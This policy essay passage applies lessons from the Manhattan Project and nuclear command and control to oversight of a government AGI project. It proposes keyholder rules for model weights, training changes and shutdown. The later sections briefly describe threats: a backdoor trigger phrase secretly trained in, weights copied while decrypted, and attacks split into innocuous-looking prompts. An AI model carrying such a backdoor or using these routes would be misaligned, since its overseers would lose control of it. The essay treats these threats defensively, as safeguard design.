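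Auditors also need independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they examine. Similarly, the project's director should have no say over its auditors' pay or promotion. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Congress has less need to trust one audit team if a second team can rerun the audit and get the same result.

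Questioning researchers directly would be an inexpensive way for Congress to learn about the project. Before confirming senior officers, the Senate Armed Services Committee already asks them to promise to give their personal views on request, even if those views differ from the administration's. Congress could ask the project's senior researchers for the same promise and question them without the director in the room. Researchers might use these meetings to lobby against decisions they disliked, as officers did in the 1990s. The committee could reduce that risk by regularly interviewing project staff it chose itself, since nobody would then have to seek out a friendly senator to be heard.

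Legislators would still need help understanding the answers. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and a senator who cannot bring an adviser to a briefing is in Rockefeller's position. A small office of cleared AI specialists could attend every restricted briefing and run its own tests on the model. Ten specialists would add only 2.5 percent to the number of people who know the secrets of a 400-person project, so the risk of leaks is a weak reason to refuse them.

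## Civilian scientists under military command in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was a secret US Army program during the Second World War whose most important workers were civilians. They understood the work far better than the officers who commanded them, and almost nobody in Congress knew what it was for. It is the closest American precedent for a military-run AGI project, so it offers a rough test of the theories. Huntington would expect scientists who had autonomy in the laboratory to leave decisions about using the bomb to the government. Janowitz would worry about how seclusion affected their judgment. Feaver would expect the program's managers to follow their own preferences if nobody monitored them.

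### The chain of command

President Roosevelt left broad policy to the Top Policy Group. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists its members as Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff General George Marshall, and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. (Aschenbrenner's remark that even the vice president did not know about the project is true only of Harry Truman, who succeeded Wallace in 1945.) In September 1942 a Military Policy Committee took charge under this group. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and the other members were a general and an admiral. The National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which Bush wrote that December, puts the committee in charge of making the bombs and of "the plans for their use as a weapon". General Groves ran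 the project under the committee's direction.

A civilian was therefore formally supervising a general, but in practice the supervision faded. When Groueff, in *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, asked which of his superiors had followed the project most closely, Groves answered "Nobody." He recalled that Marshall received a report in December 1942 and no other until August 1943, shortly before Roosevelt and Churchill met in Quebec. Groves also wrote the committee's minutes. Over time, he said, they came to list decisions he had already made instead of those the committee reached at its meetings. He thought Marshall should have demanded reports, though the arrangement suited him very well.

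Groves was recalling events from about twenty years earlier, and the reporter Catie Edmondson warns in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that some of his statements should be treated with skepticism. Bush also briefed Roosevelt from time to time. Even so, the monitoring was very weak, and Groves still built the bomb he had orders to build. Agency theory can explain his compliance. He wanted the same thing as his superiors, so he had little to gain from shirking.

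There is less evidence of what Groves would have done with an order he disliked. One hint is his record of a conversation on March 27, 1945, quoted in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002). The under secretary of war asked whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb, and Groves replied that flinching would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. Four months later, objections to using the bomb had to go through him.

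The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943) made J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, responsible for the scientific work and for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families. A separate commanding officer reported directly to Groves and looked after the soldiers, the housing and the guards, but the guards were to enforce whatever secrecy precautions Oppenheimer thought necessary. This was something like Huntington's objective control with the roles reversed, since officers left civilians alone in their professional work.

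### Why the scientists stayed out of uniform

Groves originally wanted a military laboratory with the scientists serving as officers. Oppenheimer accepted his reasons but feared that a military chain of command would make scientific decisions badly, according to the Department of Energy's *Establishing Los Alamos*. The people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit disliked the idea much more. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, physicists working on radar at MIT, thought a military environment was bad for research.

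Groves and Conant offered a compromise in their letter. The laboratory would begin "on a strictly civilian basis." Commissioned officers would make up the scientific and engineering staff once the work turned to large and dangerous experiments, but not before January 1, 1944. Groves and Conant cited the danger and the need for tighter security, but promised that no civilian would have to accept a commission. Rabi stayed at MIT and became a consultant. Bacher joined, but promised to resign as soon as the Army militarized the laboratory. *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* reports that he submitted his resignation when he accepted the job. The Army never carried out the plan.

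The scientists won the right to remain civilians mainly because Groves needed them and they had not yet joined the project. A commission would have put them under military law, making it a crime to refuse an order. As civilians, they could leave. Junior staff had less choice, because their draft deferments depended on government policy. When investigators identified suspected spies at the Berkeley laboratory, the Army drafted some of them, partly to keep them under observation.

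### Compartmentalization and the Los Alamos exception

The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, compartmentalized nearly everything it did. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that nobody could guess the purpose. Workers at the electromagnetic plant received a plausible but false account of what they were making. Groves called the policy "the very heart of security" and thought it also improved efficiency "by making our people stick to their knitting".

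Oppenheimer got an exception to compartmentalization for Los Alamos. He had argued for a laboratory where scientists could talk freely with one another, and accepted isolation from the outside world in return. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, staff could read secret documents if it would help them work better, and they learned about the rest of the laboratory's research at a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much, and the two men compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians.

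Groves conceded much less on exchanges between laboratories. In June 1943 he agreed with Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, on a list of what the two laboratories could exchange and who could exchange it. The list excluded production schedules, which Los Alamos badly needed.

It is hard to say how much compartmentalization slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that without it, the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. That figure deserves little weight, because he hated the policy and his estimate can't be tested. Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that the policy was like working "with three hands tied behind your back". James Franck, a Nobel laureate at the Chicago laboratory, is more persuasive because he admitted that the Army had been right to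 be strict, but still called the wasted talent and time a "stiff price". Groves's own behavior also counts against his claim about efficiency, since he let scientists discuss their work with each other when he needed them to design the bomb quickly.

The policy did not keep spies out. Investigators found Soviet espionage at Berkeley and Chicago, which were both under the stricter rules. At Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall separately passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, and security officers learned of it only after the war. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, reports that the project's internal history, written in 1944, stated that investigators had stopped any substantial leak. Free discussion probably helped a well-placed spy at Los Alamos learn more. In an AGI project, someone could copy the model weights without understanding them, so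 restricting what researchers may discuss would protect less than it did in the Manhattan Project, and security would depend more on controlling access to the files.

Compartmentalization made organized dissent harder. John Simpson, a young physicist in Chicago, did not know that Franck and Szilard were already debating the bomb's consequences at a senior level. According to Byers, the Army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes, though they held seminars anyway. But knowing more did not by itself produce dissent. The scientists at Los Alamos were the best informed, yet they protested very little. They were racing to finish, and Richard Feynman later said he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. The Chicago laboratory had solved its main problems by 1944, so its scientists had time to think about what came next.

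### The Interim Committee and the Franck Report

After Roosevelt died in April 1945, Stimson set up and chaired a committee to advise President Truman on atomic energy. He called it the Interim Committee because he had formed it without the knowledge of Congress. All its members were civilians. Besides Stimson, they were Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton (Arthur's brother), one official each from the State Department and the Navy Department, and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. A Scientific Panel of Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised the committee.

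On June 1 the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, and that the final choice of target was "essentially a military decision". Huntington would draw the line between civilian and military choices in almost exactly the same place. That line can be awkward, since the choice of target largely determines how many civilians die. Byers reports that historians believe Truman made the decision after seeing Byrnes that day. If so, everything the Chicago scientists sent to Washington afterwards came too late to affect it.

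Franck and six colleagues finished *The "Franck Report"* (FAS, 1945) on June 11. They claimed no authority on national or international policy but discussed both because they thought nobody could plan for atomic energy without doing so. They thought other countries might have the bomb within ten years. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control harder to negotiate, so they wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area first.

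Franck took the report to Washington himself. According to Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), a Stimson aide falsely told him that the secretary was out of town, and he left the report with an assistant. Compton attached a note objecting that it ignored the lives a quick end to the war would save. Byers says the report did discuss this. Nobody is sure whether Stimson read the report.

Four days later the Scientific Panel told the Interim Committee that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But the panel sided with Franck's group on one point when it recommended, in Atomic Archive's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it.

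### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

In July 1945 Compton had Farrington Daniels, a chemist at the Chicago laboratory, poll its scientists. About two thirds of the academic staff Daniels approached voted, and Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave the count:

| Option | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the bomb in whatever way is most effective militarily | 23 | 15% |
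| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides can cite this result as support, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over an empty bay or the destruction of a naval base. If the 69 people who chose that option meant destroying a base, 61 percent accepted a military attack at the outset. But 72 percent wanted some kind of demonstration followed by a chance to surrender. Only 19 of the 150 opposed military use altogether. Daniels sent the numbers to Compton, whose panel had endorsed direct use a month earlier.

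Szilard had meanwhile been circulating a petition. His first version opposed using the bomb at all. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was dated July 17 and had 70 signatures from Chicago, including his own. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Sixty-seven people signed at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, before military authorities stopped the petition there as a security risk.

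The petition made no progress at Los Alamos. Edward Teller had meant to collect signatures, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it, telling him that scientists had no business using that kind of political pressure. His argument resembles Huntington's ethic of neutrality, but Oppenheimer had just signed a recommendation to use the bomb, so in effect he was asking for neutrality only from scientists whom the government had not consulted.

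Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces it from Szilard to Compton, then to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, and then to Groves himself. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Groves was also looking for grounds to punish Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows that he wrote to Churchill's science adviser that day to ask about a meeting with Szilard. After the war, someone in the project drew up lists that marked each signer "Important" or "Not Important", often with the date the person's job ended.

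In *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) argued that because the public did not know about the bomb, the project's staff had to speak for the public, as "a sample of the population" who alone could form an opinion. Janowitz would have recognized this argument. The staff were an unusual sample, and the vote in Chicago suggests that even they disagreed. Still, Szilard had identified the problem with relying on shared values inside a secret program.

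Feaver wants experts to argue before a decision and obey afterwards. The scientists did this fairly well, since they asked the president to decide and did not tell the newspapers. The arrangement also requires superiors to pass the experts' arguments on, and theirs did not. Truman might well have used the bomb anyway, but he had a right to know that 70 of the people who worked on it had objected.

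### What Congress knew

Groves did not think anyone, including members of Congress, should learn the secret merely because of an official position. At first the War Department paid for the project out of funds it already had. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, so Roosevelt had Stimson, Bush and Marshall brief the congressional leaders. They told three members of the House in February. In June, Stimson and Bush told four senators, one of whom, Elmer Thomas, later wrote that he had never heard the word "fission" before. These seven of the 531 members of Congress then helped pass $800 million in funding under the heading "expediting production".

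A few other members of Congress noticed the project. When a Senate committee on wartime waste, chaired by Truman, wanted to visit the plutonium plant in Washington State, the War Department turned it away. By February 1945 the project had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people. Representative Albert Engel threatened to demand an investigation. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945), the under secretary, describes meeting Engel and two colleagues and telling them that he did not know the nature of the project. A month later he asked Groves about "flinching". He suggested calming Engel with a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads.

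That May, Engel and four other House members toured Oak Ridge with Groves for two days and were satisfied that the money was well spent. They may have been right, but they had asked about waste because they could see the construction. No member of the committee that controlled the money had asked in public whether the country should have such a weapon.

### May-Johnson, McMahon and the 1946 act

The bombing of Hiroshima made the main secret, the bomb's existence, public, but the secrecy rules remained. The Manhattan District wrote to Szilard that the end of the fighting did not change the limits on what he could release. Scientists could now discuss policy openly with Congress and the public, however, and they began doing so within weeks.

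Two lawyers working with the War Department and the Interim Committee had drafted a bill to govern atomic energy. On October 3, 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass it. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill, and its supporters presented it as civilian control, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge had tolerated Army control of their research during the war, but they saw the bill as a way for the Army to keep that control. They objected especially to penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security violations. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found the bill acceptable, so the scientists who advised the government again disagreed with their colleagues.

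The opponents wrote to Congress and went to the press. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill, and Truman withdrew his support. On December 20, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute. According to Atomic Archive, Groves opposed it because he thought it was weak on security and gave the military too little representation. He also thought part-time commissioners would be more eminent than the full-time ones McMahon wanted.

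The House wanted to give the military one seat on the new Atomic Energy Commission, but it gave way to the Senate. Time described the resulting commission as five members, "civilians all", with the military in a liaison role. The 1946 act did not settle who would have custody of the finished weapons, and later governments argued over it.

The scientists who lost inside the chain of command in July 1945 won in Congress a year later, though they were no more persuasive than before. They could now appeal to a second principal, and their letters no longer went through the officers whose power they wanted to limit. Public attention also helped, which fits Janowitz's view that soldiers and scientists need outsiders who can object.

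### The 1954 hearing

Putting civilians in charge did not protect experts who disagreed with the government. Oppenheimer became an influential adviser after the war and opposed a rapid effort to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance, citing "fundamental defects" in his character.

Much of the case against Oppenheimer was old. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, had reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party, and suggested that the Army replace him or give him bodyguards who would also watch him. Groves ordered his clearance regardless of what the files contained, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". That summer Oppenheimer also refused to tell security officers the name of a friend involved in an approach on behalf of the Soviets, until Groves ordered him to. A strict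 board could fairly hold that against anyone, but the government had known about it for eleven years.

By then the government no longer needed him, which on Feaver's theory made him easier to punish. But the theory treats punishment as a response to shirking, and Oppenheimer had not disobeyed any order about the hydrogen bomb. He had given advice that powerful people disliked. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robert Oppenheimer was wrongly stripped of security clearance, U.S. says* (2022), she found that the commission's leaders had wanted to "discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons policy". Her finding came decades after his death, too late to help advisers who had watched the hearing and drawn their own conclusions about giving unwelcome advice.

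The hearing also shows that the government can strongly penalize civilians who are not subject to military law by taking away their clearances. Without a clearance, a scientist could not work on nuclear weapons anywhere in the country.

### How far the precedent applies to AGI researchers

AGI researchers would have a better bargaining position than Oppenheimer's recruits had. Rival companies would pay them well to work outside the project, and nobody could draft them for leaving. Like Bacher, they could sign a resignation in advance that takes effect if, for example, the project puts its staff under military law. A dozen such letters from hard-to-replace people would seriously constrain a director.

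They could lose this advantage after the project began. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether it could do so without Congress. Researchers who quit or lost their clearances would then be in roughly the same position as Oppenheimer after he lost his clearance in 1954.

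The government paid for the bomb plants from the start, and companies such as DuPont worked for it under contract. No private firm already had an atomic bomb to sell. AI companies also differ in that they own their models and have investors and customers, so an officer running a national AGI project would have to bargain with them or take their property. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of these companies to a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because one person can decide to release a model that could eventually harm millions. A national project might only transfer that power to another individual. It could not hide AI from Congress as the War Department hid fission, but it could hide its newest model's capabilities.

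The most important difference from the Manhattan Project may be the absence of a declared war. Many scientists joined that project because they feared a German bomb, and Szilard's petition to Truman began with the point that this danger had passed. They stopped tolerating Army control soon after the fighting ended. A race with China has no obvious equivalent of a surrender, so restrictions that researchers accepted as temporary could last indefinitely. Congress could address this by giving the project's special powers an expiry date and voting on each renewal.

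The petition's route through Groves is the part of this history most likely to recur, because any manager has reasons to delay criticism of the program. The dissent channel that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would not have helped Szilard much, because it is for technical objections about safety and he thought the bomb would work. An AGI project would need a separate way for staff to object to how the government plans to use the model. A rule that such objections must reach the president and the congressional leaders within three days would leave the decision with elected officials and prevent managers from holding a petition until it no longer mattered.

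## Nuclear command and control as a model for access to AGI

Once the United States had a stockpile of atomic bombs, it had to decide who would hold them, who could order their use, and what should happen if an attack killed that person. Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures, communications and locks that carries out those decisions. Harris and Harris consider it a good example for a superintelligence project because both have to balance security, speed and democratic accountability. The example suits the project's rare decisions, such as copying the model's weights, but fits everyday use of the model much less well.

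### The always/never dilemma

According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, an American nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason". Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because steps that help meet one half of the requirement often make the other harder to meet. For example, a bomb in a distant vault is less likely to go off without permission than one already on an aircraft, but it might not reach the aircraft in time.

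*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) adds civilian control as a third requirement, since political leaders want much more of it over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones. Civilian control can conflict with the other two requirements. For instance, if only the president can order a launch, an enemy who kills the president may prevent any retaliation.

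Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) traces how the United States moved between assertive and delegative control of nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, civilians keep the weapons themselves or make them unusable without their permission. Under delegative control, officers hold usable weapons and civilians trust them to wait for orders. American policy was assertive just after the war, became delegative between 1953 and 1958, and began returning to assertive control in 1959.

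The difference matters most when communications fail. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, Narang (2019) explains that an assertive system then fails safe, because nobody can fire, while a delegative one "fails deadly", because whoever holds the weapons still can. He argues that every nuclear state has to hand over usable weapons at some point and can only choose when. Britain does so in peacetime, since its missile submarines carry everything the crew needs to launch. Pakistan would probably do so early in a war with India. China seems to plan to wait until very late, perhaps until after a nuclear strike on its own territory. Narang has to infer much of this, because governments keep these arrangements secret.

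He also separates the ability to use a weapon from the authority to use it. A British submarine crew always has the ability but normally lacks the authority. In an AGI project, an engineer with full access to the computers could run or copy the model even without the authority to do so.

### Who held the warheads

The 1946 Atomic Energy Act left nuclear weapons with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission unless the president directed otherwise. *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how quickly custody moved to the military. When Eisenhower took office in 1953, the United States had about 1,000 nuclear bombs, and the commission held all but a few dozen. When he left in 1961, it had about 18,000, and the military held 90 percent.

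Civilian custody of nuclear weapons ended through a series of small steps rather than a single presidential decision. Belk listed these steps for President Kennedy's national security adviser in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961). In 1950 the military took some bomb parts to bases in Britain without the nuclear cores. In 1951 Truman transferred some weapons without consulting the commission first, according to Wellerstein. In 1953 Eisenhower gave the military enough cores to match the parts it already had. By 1956 the commission could appoint military officers as its own "custodians", so soldiers might be guarding the weapons on behalf of civilians. That year Eisenhower also agreed that the whole stockpile would pass to the military automatically in an emergency.

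Wellerstein gives three reasons for the change. The Soviet threat made speed seem more important, and later commissioners fought less hard to keep the weapons. The third reason is that some early bombs had removable cores, which civilians could keep until the last moment, but later designs sealed the core inside. He adds that engineers could have kept the cores separate if civilian custody had still been a priority.

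A civilian department could hold the project's weights in a similar way, by running the model on its own computers and letting military users send requests over a network. Commanders would have good reasons to ask for local copies, because a submarine can't count on a network connection and an enemy might cut the cable to a base. Even if each exception were sensible, the military might hold most of the copies after ten years. Congress could require a report whenever a copy leaves civilian custody, so that somebody would notice the trend. Engineers could also make each local copy stop working unless the department renewed its key every week, though a submarine out of contact for longer would lose its model.

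Civilian custody might also achieve less than its supporters hope. Wellerstein points out that the commission did not keep the arsenal to a reasonable size. But he thinks Truman and the commission's first chairman, David Lilienthal, were right to distrust the military's early enthusiasm for the bomb, and that a more casual attitude could have been disastrous.

### Locks and two-person teams

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy worried about the security of American nuclear weapons in Europe and stopped sending more until the government had plans to install these locks. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), his order of June 6, covered all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them.

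Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed several possible purposes for the locks in a memorandum that accompanies *NSAM 160*. The easiest to achieve was stopping a single psychotic person. It was harder to meet the legal and political requirements for American control, and harder still to stop American or allied forces from using the weapons without permission at a time of high tension. A military unit with its own engineers and a week to work might get past a lock that would stop one person with a wrench.

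The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) calls for measures that "prevent or delay unauthorized use", and Narang writes that experts have always understood permissive action links as a way to delay. A delay may be enough for a warhead because troops can use the time to take it back.

The nearest equivalent to a warhead lock for model weights is encryption, which could hold off a thief for much longer if the key is stored elsewhere. But the project has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who copies them while they are decrypted can use them without the key. The original would still be there, so the theft might go unnoticed.

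The two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone works on a nuclear weapon. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) gives the example of the Titan II missile, whose two launch keys were too far apart for one person to turn at the same time. The U.S. Air Force also checks the reliability of the people who work with the weapons.

A Department of Defense directive also bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is the category of secrets about how someone might defeat a weapon's safeguards. A similar rule would be useful in an AGI project, which could keep researchers who study ways around the model's refusals away from the keys to its weights.

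### The president's sole authority

The two-person rule doesn't apply to the president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. The National Security Archive (2020) traces presidential control over nuclear use to Truman, who had seen the effects of the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* calls this control precarious because presidents may defer to military experts on how to exercise it, even though it might look like the greatest possible civilian control over the deadliest weapons.

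Gibbons reports that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, that members of Congress have introduced bills to limit a president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. A group of Nobel laureates asked every nuclear state to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* goes further and argues that nuclear war is too fast and destructive for any democracy to control adequately.

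The best argument for sole authority is the lack of time. A president who learns of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide, and a second person might be asleep or dead. Few decisions about AGI would be that urgent. A training run takes weeks to prepare, so letting the president alone order a change to the model's loyalties would save almost no time. The project could therefore adopt the two-person rule without the exception for the president, at least for irreversible steps.

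### Orders in advance

Predelegation is a president's advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. In May 1957, Eisenhower authorized instructions that allowed the armed forces to use them when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a presidential decision. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

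Predelegation has advantages. It costs almost nothing, and the president can make the permission as narrow as necessary and withdraw it once communications return. The usual line of succession might work badly in a nuclear war, because few of the officials in it would know the plans.

Advance orders can also be crude. In 1968 a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing and certain other conditions were met. President Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that commanders could respond to only one of the two, and could answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

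Predelegation conflicts with locks as well. A commander who is supposed to act when no orders come from Washington needs everything required to issue a valid order, and could then issue an unauthorized one that looks genuine to everyone below. Feaver and Geers conclude that predelegation helps with "always" but weakens both "never" and civilian control. They find the case for it stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-armed air defense missiles, than for offensive ones.

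### Rules for a model

The always/never dilemma applies to at least four things that people might do with the project's model.

| Action | "Always" | "Never" | If nobody can reach the keyholders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using the model | Authorized users can get help, even during an attack | Nobody uses it for a purpose outside their mandate | Continue approved defensive work and start nothing new |
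| Copying the weights | A backup survives if an attack destroys one data center | No copy reaches a machine outside the approved list | Make no copies |
| Changing its training | Staff can repair a dangerous fault quickly | Nobody secretly removes a safeguard or adds a loyalty | Keep the current version, or return to the last approved one |
| Shutting it down | Staff can stop it whenever it is doing harm | No spy or saboteur switches off something the country depends on | Let one person on site pause it |

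Three of these actions resemble a launch, because doing nothing is usually safer. Shutting the model down is different, because a running model could keep doing harm until someone stops it. Stopping it should therefore take fewer people than starting it.

An unnecessary shutdown could also do harm, though. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) says the June export order against Anthropic caused an 18-day outage, and wants the government to have options short of a shutdown. The project could let any keyholder pause the model for an hour and require a second keyholder to extend the pause. If the model also protected government networks, the project would need a simpler system ready to take over during a pause.

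Changes to training need the strictest rule of the four. Suppose an engineer secretly trains the model to obey anyone who types a certain phrase. The keyholders could then approve every later use correctly and still not control the model, because the engineer could also give it orders. This risk has no close equivalent for warheads, which can't be trained to follow another person's orders.

### How many keyholders?

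In an invented example, each keyholder has a 1 percent chance of approving an abusive order and a 5 percent chance of being unavailable when the project needs a legitimate order, independently of the other keyholders.

| Approval rule | Chance that abuse gets through | Chance that a legitimate order fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One keyholder | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
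| Any two of three | About 0.03% | About 0.7% |

A two-key rule shows the always/never dilemma in its simplest form. Each keyholder is assumed to have, independently, a 1 percent chance of being corrupt and a 95 percent chance of being available. Requiring a second keyholder's approval lowers the chance of abuse from 1 percent to 0.01 percent (0.01 × 0.01), because both would have to be corrupt. It also raises the chance that a legitimate order fails from 5 percent to 9.75 percent (1 − 0.95²), because both must be available.

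With three keyholders, any two of whom can grant access, the chance of abuse is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. The chance that at least two are unavailable is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent. Both are much lower than the 1 percent chance of abuse and 5 percent chance of unavailability with a single keyholder.

This result depends on the keyholders being independent. Suppose all three always obey the same director, who has a 1 percent chance of ordering an abuse. The total chance of abuse is about 1.03 percent, slightly higher than with one keyholder. If each keyholder had an even chance of refusing, the total would fall to about 0.5 percent, and if each refused nine times out of ten, it would fall to about 0.06 percent. Adding more keyholders who obey the same director would not reduce the risk, so their willingness to refuse matters much more than their number.

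A director who could replace keyholders might keep replacing them until two agreed. The project could slow this down by delaying every replacement by 30 days and telling the congressional leaders immediately. It would be better still if the keyholders reported to different officials, such as the secretary of energy, the secretary of defense and someone the president could not easily fire. But both secretaries work for the president, and courts might not let Congress protect the third official from dismissal.

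Keyholders can also fail together without having the same boss. One attack could cut off all three if they worked in the same building. If they all relied on the same summary of a proposed operation, an error in it might lead them all to make the same mistake.

The project could measure the 5 percent in this example much more easily than the 1 percent. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes how the US military estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and do everything needed to carry it out. The project could run drills to see how often keyholders answered. It couldn't use drills to measure how often a trusted official would betray the country, so it would still have to guess the 1 percent, which is the most important number.

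### The questions Harris and Harris ask

Harris and Harris spoke to specialists in nuclear deterrence and security for their chapter on the chain of command. The chapter mostly lists questions because, they say, nobody has designed oversight for a project like this. The table lists five of those questions with the matching nuclear practice and possible answers.

| Question | Nuclear practice | Possible answer for the project |
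| --- | --- | --- |
| How many people must sign off independently, and on which decisions? | Two people near a weapon, but only the president for a launch | Two of three for copying weights, changing training and attacking foreign networks |
| Who checks the chain of command for duress, foreign influence and insecure communications? | Reliability screening and drills | Inspectors from outside the chain, who sometimes send false orders as a test |
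| Which codes and keys should the project use, and how can it check prompts? | Coded locks and authenticated orders | Signed requests, permanent records and limits on what the model can reach |
| Which decisions can a few people make on the spot? | Predelegation | Defending the project's own network |
| How can the project remove a compromised leader without making the removal process a target too? | Superiors can remove officers, but nobody can quickly remove a president | Any keyholder can suspend a leader's access for three days while an outside panel decides |

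They support their fourth question by stating that base commanders or similar personnel have authority to launch nuclear weapons in some contexts. The historical record supports this for senior commanders, but Feaver and Geers write that the public does not know whether any predelegation still exists. The United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some of it in 1976.

Harris and Harris also ask what culture would balance speed with caution, and how capabilities from the secure project could eventually reach the free market. The second question did not arise for nuclear warheads, because they have no civilian buyers.

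### A launch order and a prompt

Harris and Harris point out that nuclear operators have very few choices, roughly where to aim and whether to launch, while an AI user can type anything. A nuclear code can prove that an order came from the right person. The same check would work for a prompt, but it wouldn't show how the model will respond.

Suppose an officer with valid authority asks the model to keep the power grid running during a weekend when cyberattacks are expected. The model might repair faulty software, disconnect a hospital to protect the rest of the grid, or break into a computer in another country. The keyholders who approved the request may not have thought of the last two. An officer with bad intentions could also divide an attack into many requests that each look harmless. It would therefore be safer to limit the networks and tools the model can use than to rely on checking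 the wording of each request.

Constant use also makes it impractical to approve each request individually. If 400 staff each made 50 requests a day, and two reviewers spent one minute each on every request, the reviews would take about 667 hours a day, which is a full day's work for 83 people, or a fifth of the staff. Reviewers under that pressure would soon approve requests without reading them.

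The project would have to reserve joint approval for a few major decisions and give standing permission for most others, which is a form of predelegation. Military cyber operations are a closer precedent for this than nuclear war. Feaver and Geers note that the United States is almost always under some kind of cyberattack, and that an attack may do its damage before even a local commander can respond. They expect some automated defense to be inevitable. But they are much more cautious about striking back, because defenders often don't know who attacked them, and most attacks are less harmful than the mistakes a hasty response could cause. By the same reasoning, the project's model could block an intruder in the project's own network without approval, but would need two people's approval to enter anyone else's.

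Gibbons criticizes the nuclear analogy for a different reason. A launch kills people directly, whereas she expects most of the harm from AI to come later, when other people misuse a model that a company has released. She quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful and adaptable capability. A closed project that never released its model would avoid much of this problem, unless it gave copies to a dozen agencies with thousands of users each. Gibbons still finds the analogy useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility.

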